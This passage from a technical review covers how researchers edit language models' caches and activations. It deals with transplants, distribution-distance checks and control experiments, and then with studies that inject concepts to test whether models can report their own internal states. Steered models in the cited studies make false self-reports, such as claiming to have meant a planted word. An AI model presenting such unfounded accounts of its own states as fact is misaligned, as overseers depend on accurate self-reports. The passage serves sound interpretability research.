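y_B = 0.25
y_C = u₃ + c − 1

The network chooses the class with the highest value, and A wins a tie with B. For the first edited state, y_A and y_B are both 0.25 and y_C is c − 0.5. The network outputs A, as the experimenter intended, unless c exceeds 0.75, in which case it outputs C. On natural states u₃ is zero, so C can't win unless c exceeds 1.25. (The paper puts this limit at 1, but y_C is only zero when c is 1.) With c between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited state produces a class that no natural state would.

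In a cache experiment, the context could be the customer's next message. An edit might change the decision about the order as predicted and also change how the model answers a later question about delivery times. Repeating the edit with different questions and surrounding text can expose such changes, but nobody can test every context.

### Keeping edited states close to natural ones

Some edits depend on a trained component, which researchers can train to avoid unnatural states. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a change of coordinates in which a few numbers represent one variable, such as the order's status. The experimenter then swaps only those numbers between two runs. The usual training rewards only the predicted output, so the learned swap can produce that output through a hidden pathway.

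Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. For each edited state ĥ, they collect natural states that have the values the edit is supposed to produce, and average them to get a target h*. The penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

The penalty falls as the edited state gets closer to the target and points in a more similar direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving the penalty a small weight brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

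They also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the coordinates that represent the variables. On synthetic data with ten classes, training on this penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007 between the edited and natural distributions, compared with 0.032 for the usual training. The edits produced the predicted class 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.7%. The benefit was clearer when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Accuracy on the new classes was higher with the penalty, and runs with a larger distance in training tended to have lower accuracy on those classes.

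Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance doesn't guarantee that the hidden pathways are gone. The penalty also treats harmless and harmful divergences alike, and the researchers have no general method for telling them apart. The target can also be wrong. In the small network above, the average of the A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't recognize as A. The penalty can't repair an ordinary transplant, because the entries come from a fixed donor and there is nothing to train.

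Another approach is to measure the distance and flag suspicious edits. Nadaf's library records the activations of each component on ordinary inputs, computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and gives an edited activation a the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for directions in which the activations naturally vary more. The library flags anything above 2.

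A limit of 2 is reasonable for a single number but too low for a long vector. If an activation has d numbers that follow a Gaussian distribution, natural values of D are usually close to √d. In Nadaf's models, d is 4,096 and √d is 64, so with an accurate covariance matrix the check would flag practically every natural activation. A better limit would come from the distances of ordinary activations that the researcher didn't use to estimate μ and Σ.

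The library then labels a flagged edit "harmless" if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in score, and "pernicious" otherwise. These labels describe the size of the effect and are little help in judging whether the conclusion is sound. A large effect may be genuine, and a dormant change has no effect in the context tested.

A small distance does not guarantee safety either. The point (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is at zero distance from the mean of the two A states, yet the network treats it differently from both. Checking entries one at a time also misses the main problem with transplants, which is that natural entries can form an unnatural combination. A line-break entry from a "shipped" prompt is natural by itself, but not when combined with "pending" entries. The nearest-key replacements by Deng and colleagues, described earlier, were all genuine keys close to the originals,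 and they still reduced accuracy to zero.

The most direct way to check the route is to compare the edited run with a run on a real prompt that states the change. In the order example, the researcher could replace "pending" with "shipped" in the prompt, or append a line saying that the order has shipped, and then compare the two runs' attention weights and active units in later layers. Grant and colleagues recommend looking for units that become active only under the edit. If there are none, a hidden pathway is less likely, but the two runs could still use the same units in different ways. An appended line also adds tokens, so the researcher should expect some differences from the edited run even if the edit is sound.

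### "The answer changed, so the edited content mattered"

An edit can change an answer by disrupting the model's computation, so researchers need to record what the new answer is as well as whether the answer changed. In the filler-token transplants in *Reading Between the Dots*, the recipient gave the donor's answer 13% of the time on the addition problems described earlier.

The study repeated the experiment with equations such as "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" It used 409 pairs of problems that asked for the same final calculation but with a different value for its variable. Transplanting the entries at 100 dots moved the donor's answer from about 236th place to 15th. The recipient's answer changed in 34.7% of cases but became the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so more than four fifths of the changed answers were some other number.

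The rise in rank is good evidence that the dots held information about the donor's problem, but it could overstate the effect. If the transplant made the model's own answer less likely, many other numbers would become more likely, and the donor's answer might be among them. Repeating the test with an unrelated donor would show how much of the rise depends on the original donor.

A third task, adding the atomic numbers of two elements, provides a partial control. The donor and recipient problems shared one of the two elements. The study first used a decoding method to find the dots at which the other element's atomic number was readable, then transplanted different sets of dots.

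| Dots transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Recipient gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the number was readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |

General damage from overwriting dots can't easily explain this pattern, because changing 41 of them had much less effect than changing the other 12. But the entries at those 41 dots may have been more alike in the donor and recipient, which would make transplanting them a smaller edit.

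Ding and colleagues varied the donor instead of the position. They transplanted the values from the last four layers at the latent steps, along with the model's current internal state, then let the model write its answer freely. An exact donor had all the numbers needed for the new answer, and a partial donor matched only some. The table gives the results for their main model.

| Donor | New answer, as predicted | Recipient's old answer | Outside the expected answers |
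|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 96.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Exact, but about books or coins instead of balls, or the reverse | 97.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Partial | 0.0% | 5.0% | 86.7% |
| Random | 1.7% | 2.3% | 84.3% |

Every kind of donor changed at least 95% of the answers, so counting only changed answers would have made the donors look almost equally effective. Only the exact donors produced the predicted answer. They did so even when the donor problem was about different objects, so the effect didn't depend on the wording. Transplanting the cache entries without the current internal state gave nearly the same result.

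The evidence from the partial donors is harder to interpret because the paper describes them inconsistently. According to one passage, they keep both numbers that determine the answer and change only how many balls Alice starts with and gives away. According to another, they change one of the inputs. The second description fits the results better, since a donor that kept both numbers would itself have the predicted answer.

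The scoring method also matters. Ding and colleagues usually scored a transplant by comparing the probabilities of a few fixed answers. With random donors, the predicted answer was the most probable of these 42% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of problem. When the model could write any answer, its most likely answer was the predicted one only 2% to 5% of the time. This difference arose because the damaged model mostly assigned higher probability to numbers that weren't on the list.

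Several controls can distinguish damage from a real transfer of information. They work best in the order shown, because if one fails, the results of later ones are hard to interpret.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the editing code with no edit and reproduce the normal output exactly | Errors in the modified attention code or the position counter | Errors in the step that writes new entries |
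| Copy the recipient's own entries back into place | Damage from the copying step, such as lost precision | Damage from entries that belong to another text |
| Use a wrong donor | The possibility that any foreign entries would have the same effect | Which part of the right donor's content mattered |
| Edit random positions | The possibility that an edit anywhere would work | Whether the chosen entries are special or just differ more from the recipient's |
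| Add random noise as long as the real change | An effect that depends only on the size of the edit | An effect of direction, since noise rarely points the way natural differences do |

In the noise control, the researcher should match the noise to the edit's change in length, separately for keys and values in every layer, because models tolerate much larger errors in values. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, this control showed that the size of the change couldn't explain the donor's effect. But when noise does harm, a genuine donor that produces a change of the same size may still be harmless.

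Deng and colleagues used most of these controls in the earlier experiment, which replaced residual streams to supply a missing answer. They first confirmed that their attention code reproduced the model's normal text exactly. Copying the recipient's own streams back left accuracy at 0.200, the same as with no edit. They also copied the donor's streams into the wrong positions.

| Layer | Right positions | Wrong positions |
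|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.550 | 0.058 |
| 12 | 0.567 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 0.567 | 0.408 |
| 20 | 0.575 | 0.425 |

Up to layer 12, the wrong positions scored below 0.200, so the misplaced streams damaged the model without supplying the answer. From layer 16, the misplaced streams raised accuracy to about twice the unedited level. The right positions scored highest at layer 20, but an edit there is weak evidence of where the information has to be, because the model could use much of it in the wrong place. Deng and colleagues therefore base their conclusion on layers 4 to 12.

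Edits with a trained component need one more control, because the component may memorize answers. Deng and colleagues trained an adapter that helped a model use another run's cache, and tested it on questions whose answers weren't in the training data. With one donor cache, a wrong donor scored below the floor, as it should. When the model could choose from several caches, accuracy with wrong donors rose above the floor, so Deng and colleagues subtract the wrong-donor score from the result in those tests.

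### What sufficiency and necessity claims require

Entries are sufficient for an answer if putting them into a recipient produces it, and necessary if the model can't give the answer without them. The exact donors in *SCIT* support the claim that the latent values are sufficient in the main model, but only under the conditions that were held fixed. For instance, transplanting values but not keys shows that the donor's values are sufficient when the recipient's keys determine how much attention they get.

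To test necessity, Ding and colleagues replaced the recipient's entries with those from a random problem of the same type and checked whether the recipient's original answer was still the most likely candidate. The original answer remained most likely in only 21% of 360 cases after they replaced the values in the last four layers, but in every case after they replaced the keys in those layers or the values in the first eight. In a second model, trained with a related method, it remained most likely in 61% of cases after they replaced the late values. The researchers had required a drop of at least 50 percentage points, so they don't claim necessity for that model.

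Replacing entries is an imperfect test of whether the model needs them, because it adds false information as well as removing the original. The random problem's values might override information the model could otherwise have found elsewhere, as the planted notes did in Li's experiments. The result for keys is also weaker than it looks, because two problems with the same wording probably have similar keys. Swapping them may change little even if the model depends on having keys of that kind.

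Removing the information without adding any would test more directly whether the model needs it. When Ding and colleagues zeroed all the latent values in the main model, the original answer remained ranked first in 42.5% of cases, compared with 90% when they zeroed the latent keys. When they zeroed the prompt's keys and values, it remained first in 25.4%, about the rate expected from guessing. Zeros can disrupt attention, as shown earlier, so this test has a different weakness from the replacement test. Because both tests caused damage, it is more plausible that the model needs the latent values, although neither test shows how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

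Both kinds of claim also apply only to the trained model the researchers tested. In the main model, transplanting the values from only the ninth and tenth layers produced the predicted answer in 88% to 91% of cases. In the three models that Ding and colleagues later trained with the same method, the same transplant produced the predicted answer in only 5% to 14% of cases, even though those models solved 94% to 99% of the unedited problems.

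## What do cache injections show about models' reports on their own states?

Researchers also edit caches to test whether a model can report on its own internal states. They plant a concept in the entries for earlier text and then ask the model whether it notices anything. If it says yes and names the concept, it may have read the concept from its earlier states, or it may only have detected that the cache was abnormal. The edit may also have just made the model more likely to say "yes" or to use words related to the concept.

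### Lindsey's injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models could detect a concept injected into their activations. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one, adding the vector from just before this question onward. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one.

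The vector stayed active while the model wrote its answer, so once the model had said "yes", the vector itself made the concept's name a likely next word. The correct name is therefore weak evidence that the model had detected the concept. Lindsey accepts this and treats the initial "yes" as the result that needs explaining.

Another of Lindsey's experiments changed only earlier states. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the states before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant the word. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its states before the reply, but its claim to have meant the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

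### Removing the vector before asking

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the steered prefill described earlier, in which they removed the vector before asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct about injected thoughts. In the steered first turn, they told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts. They then began its answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next word was "yes". In a post about the paper, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues point out that reading only the next token leaves the model no room to reason in writing.

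| | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| No explanatory document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The figures are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. The document, which described how the cache carries earlier states to later tokens and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised false positives by only 0.6 percentage points. Judging by these averages, injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. The document therefore made the model's answer much more sensitive to the injection, rather than just making "yes" more likely in general.

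### What the controls exclude

| Control | Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text with and without injection | The answers still differed | Inferring the injection from the text |
| Factual questions with an obvious answer | Shifts below 0.2 points | A large general push toward "yes" |
| Questions with no clear answer | Shifts of up to 8.0 points | A strong effect on every uncertain answer |
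| Questions that people often get wrong | Shifts of up to 25.8 points | Little, because these answers moved too |
| Random noise as long as the concept vector | 0.24 points on average, against 21.1 for concepts | The idea that any change of that size is enough |
| Choosing among nine concepts | Up to 1.66 of 3.17 bits | A signal with no content |

The factual questions are a weaker control than they seem because the probability of "yes" starts so low. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.001% when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. Multiplying those odds by 80 raises the probability to only 0.08%, an increase within the range of shifts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed. To rule out a general push toward "yes", researchers have to compare odds or logits, or use questions that start from similar probabilities.

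In several conditions, the answers to control questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved more than the answer about injected thoughts. With the explanatory document, however, the answer about injected thoughts moved by 39.1 points, more than the answers to any group of control questions.

Random noise is a better control for a general push toward "yes" because the question, and so the starting probability, stays the same. On one of the 16 prompts tested, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 10.9 points, while concept vectors raised it by 45.1. But such noise can't rule out an effect of direction.

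In the identification test, the model saw a numbered list of the nine concepts and a "no injection" option, and had to answer with a number. The order changed between trials, so a tendency to produce the word "death" would not by itself select the right number. With nine equally likely concepts, the uncertainty about which one was injected is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Under the best prompt, the model's answers removed 1.66 bits.

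Success varied widely by concept. Under that prompt, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was injected and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Some high rates partly reflect the model's general preference for a concept. With the standard question and the explanatory document, the model picked "programming" in 99.7% of the trials that injected it, but also in 43% of trials on average across all nine injected concepts. It picked "love" in only 38.9% of the trials that injected it, but that was eight times its average rate across all nine.

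The identification figures come from applying the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, which converts the residual stream there into word probabilities as if it were the final one. The probability of "yes" rose from about layer 48, approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Identification also fell there. The upper layers therefore contained information about the injection that mostly didn't reach the answer, so being able to read a concept at layer 62 doesn't mean the model has reported it.

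### How much the prompt matters

The researchers tested 24 combinations of question and document. They scored each by balanced accuracy, which averages the probability of "yes" with an injection and of "no" without one, so guessing scores 50%. The best score, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", paired with meaningless Latin filler. The researchers note that the model could answer this question from the concept itself, without detecting that it had been injected.

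Another prompt, which wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, worked about as well as the accurate description. The model apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document instead lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model answered "yes" 97% of the time without any injection. Those figures imply that injection lowered the rate of "yes" answers to about 73%. On Qwen2.5-72B, the same document and question gave a balanced accuracy of 88.6%.

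Pearson-Vogel and colleagues chose the nine concepts partly because the model detected them well, so a random sample might give lower rates. In Qwen-32B, prompts that made detection more sensitive also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), but the link was not significant in either larger model. Identification was also best under a prompt for which detection was no better than chance. The researchers therefore claim only that the model's responses and internal states carry information about which concept was injected, not that the model monitors its own thinking.

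### Detecting a change without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer, but it correctly named at most 13.9% of the concepts at any layer. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time and had no evident relation to the injected concept, which suggests that the model detected a change without identifying what had changed.

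Two further tests separated detection from identification. Writing the concept into the conversation beforehand, as an unexplained reply such as "Bread.", raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When the steering stopped before the model answered, detection was almost unchanged, but the model mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers.

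Steering also produced other false claims. At one layer and strength, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where it reported injections in itself clearly more often.

They argue that the identification result of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues shows only that the effects of steering persist in the cache, not that the model recognizes them. For example, if injecting "death" altered the earlier cache entries, the word "death" in the list might match those entries better than the other options. That match could raise the probability of the right digit even if the model did not recognize that the concept had been injected.

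Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that an alarm without content couldn't explain identification, because the model's choices carried at least 0.52 bits of information under all 24 prompts. But they grant that such an alarm, together with a concept that persists in the cache, could produce everything they observed.

### Telling an injection from an unusual prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials that changed only the text, using a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which both passed the original test, often labeled these trials as injections. When the researchers added a third option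 for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections.

An obsessive prompt is a text, so the cache it produces is reachable by definition. If a model also reports an injection when given such a prompt, its "yes" can't be a response specifically to caches that no text could produce.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulated prompt also changes internal states. A model that confuses a manipulated prompt with a direct change to its states may have access to the change and be wrong only about its source. They haven't tested whether their own signal distinguishes the two. Singh and colleagues also steered the model during the question, so their result may not carry over to a concept planted in earlier cache entries.

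In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject the contrast between introspection and detecting an anomaly. They count detecting a change inside the model as introspective access if the model's report depends on that change, doesn't rely on text the model has already written, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

Their task required models to locate an injection as well as detect it. They added a concept vector at one of ten labeled tokens, and the model had to name the token or answer "none". Three models named the right token in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without one. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was below chance. The researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best,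 so these rates don't describe concepts in general.

Zou and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism to specific attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which one. These later heads attended mainly to the token just after the altered one. As with the line break after the order's status, the model got its information from a later entry that the change had affected, rather than from the altered token.

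Singh and colleagues would still want more, because they reserve the word "introspection" for reports that rest on a representation of the state as the model's own. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector gets too long. The rule might detect injections reliably, but nobody would say that it monitors itself. They suggest checking whether a model does more than this by using long vectors without an intervention, or interventions that leave the vectors' length normal. They add that even if a model passed their test with three options, that wouldn't settle whether it introspects. The disagreement is therefore partly about the facts and partly about how much "introspection" should require.

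### Less certainty instead of detection

A blog post, *Introspection or entropy?*, proposes that injection makes a model less certain of whatever it was going to answer. A model that would otherwise confidently answer "no" then moves toward "yes", whether it is asked about an injected thought or whether the Earth is flat. Across 14 open models, injection moved answers to both kinds of question, about injected thoughts and about facts, by about the same amount on average, although individual models differed widely. Injecting the concept named in the question moved answers toward "yes" no more than injecting an unrelated concept did.

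The account also predicts that answers to questions with an obvious "yes" will move toward "no". This happened in several models, but others moved the opposite way. The fall from 97% to about 73% in Llama-3.3-70B also fits the prediction.

One of the researchers who ran the cache experiment replied in the comments that the post's experiments kept the vector active while the model answered, which adds noise to the answer. In the cache experiment, steering had stopped before the question. That rules out direct interference with the answer, but the altered entries could still make a model less certain, as the large shifts on commonly mistaken questions suggest. Lower certainty explains less well why random noise barely changed answers to the same question. It also doesn't explain identification well, because lower certainty alone doesn't favor the right concept.

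### Seen or thought?

A model that can name a planted concept may still be wrong about where it came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that process images. The researchers asked each model what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. With a gray image, Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials. It reported a thought in 0.3% of trials with no injection.

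The researchers also measured how strongly the injection pushes a model to say the concept word. With the same injection, Gemma gave the exact word 3.3% of the time when asked for the first word that came to mind, and 31.3% of the time when asked about injected thoughts. The push alone therefore doesn't explain Gemma's answers. Four of the five other models allowed this comparison, and they named the concept no more often when asked about thoughts than when asked for a first word.

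When the image showed an unrelated object, Gemma's rate of correct thought reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. To find out at which layers the image had this effect, the researchers replaced the states at all 256 image tokens with those from a gray image, at a chosen layer and every layer above it.

| Replacement starts at | Correct thought reports | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 32.7% | The object has not yet affected the report |
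| Layer 15 | 33.3% | The same |
| Layer 25 or later | 0.7% to 2.7% | Text tokens have already absorbed the image |

After the late replacements, Gemma reported seeing the injected concept in 69% to 77% of trials. Every row combines lower-layer states from one image with higher-layer states from another, so the mixture alone can't explain the loss. The information the text tokens had already attended to evidently determined whether Gemma reported the concept as a thought or as something visible.

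In another test, the researchers added concept vectors only at the image tokens during prefill. At layer 21, Gemma claimed to see the concept in 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. It used the content of the altered cache but wrongly attributed it to the image. Random vectors at the same tokens led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials, but that figure comes from vectors four times as strong.

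### What an unreachable cache adds

Mishra and colleagues proved that steered states almost surely match no prompt, but an unreachable cache isn't enough to make a model answer "yes". Random noise also produces an unreachable cache, and it hardly changed the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used a version of the model fine-tuned on harmful behavior to fill the first part of the cache, then asked the original model about it. "Yes" answers rose by only 0.8 points on the injection question, compared with 11.9 on questions with no clear answer. According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), models don't report injected pain states either. The obsessive prompts also show that a model can answer "yes" without an unreachable cache.

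The text was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answers must have come from internal states. That is a form of access, even if the model detects only that something is unusual. It doesn't show that the model can report its ordinary states, although vgel and colleagues write in their post that if models detect injections, "it stands to reason" that they can access naturally occurring activations too. A detector that responds to a strong, artificial signal can be useless for weaker, natural ones, and the "yes" might arise through a hidden pathway that ordinary states never activate. Lindsey also warns that models never encounter injections in training.

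The main experiment in *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) uses no steering, so the states it tests are closer to ordinary ones. The researchers gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is. After the model answered "Paris", they replaced its cache entries for the question and answer with those from a run where the question and answer were worded the same but the document was different. They then asked the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

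In every case that met the experiment's criteria, the model gave the report that the donor would have given. After a transplant, a model whose own document was about snow attributed "Paris" to the document, because the donor's document gave Paris as the capital of France. Deleting or replacing the document's cache entries after the answer never changed the report. Transplants from a donor of the same type, which would have given the same report, didn't change it either, so mixing two runs wasn't enough to cause the effect.

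This is good evidence that the models read a trace left by ordinary processing. The trace might record only that a supporting document was present, not that the model used it. The transplanted report was also false for the recipient, whose document did not mention France. A report can be wrong even when it depends on internal states, as this one and Lindsey's "bread" reports did.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

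Such an experiment needs a concept that is in the cache without steering but not in the text the model can consult. Another of Lindsey's findings suggests a way to get one. When Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", their internal states at the sentence's tokens moved toward that word's vector, but the copied sentence stayed the same.

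A researcher could first check that an open model shows the same effect on this task with several words. The recipient's instruction might name "trumpets". After the model has processed the sentence, the researcher would replace the sentence's cache entries with those from a donor told to think about "aquariums", and mask the instruction so that the question's tokens can't attend to it. A control donor's instruction would also name "trumpets", with different wording but the same length, so that the control transplant still combines entries from two texts but doesn't change the word.

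The researcher would then ask the model three questions, each in a separate run: which word from a shuffled list it had in mind while copying, whether anyone had altered its states, and which word from the list it would like to pick. The accounts predict different results.

| Account | "Trumpets" donor | "Aquariums" donor |
|---|---|---|
| The model notices an abnormal cache | Reports an alteration | Reports an alteration about as often, but doesn't favor "aquariums" |
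| The entries push it toward a word | No shift toward "aquariums" | Picks "aquariums" equally often for both questions about words |
| The model reads its earlier state | No shift toward "aquariums" | Picks "aquariums" mainly when asked what it had in mind |

The results could also be mixed, since a model might both notice that its cache is abnormal and read the content. To connect the test to the injection experiments, researchers could add a run steered with the "aquariums" vector, at a strength that changes the sentence's entries by a similar amount. If the model named the word after steering but not after the transplant, its success with injected concepts would be little evidence that it can report its ordinary states. If it named the word in both cases, researchers could repeat the unedited task with many words and measure how often its reports are correct.
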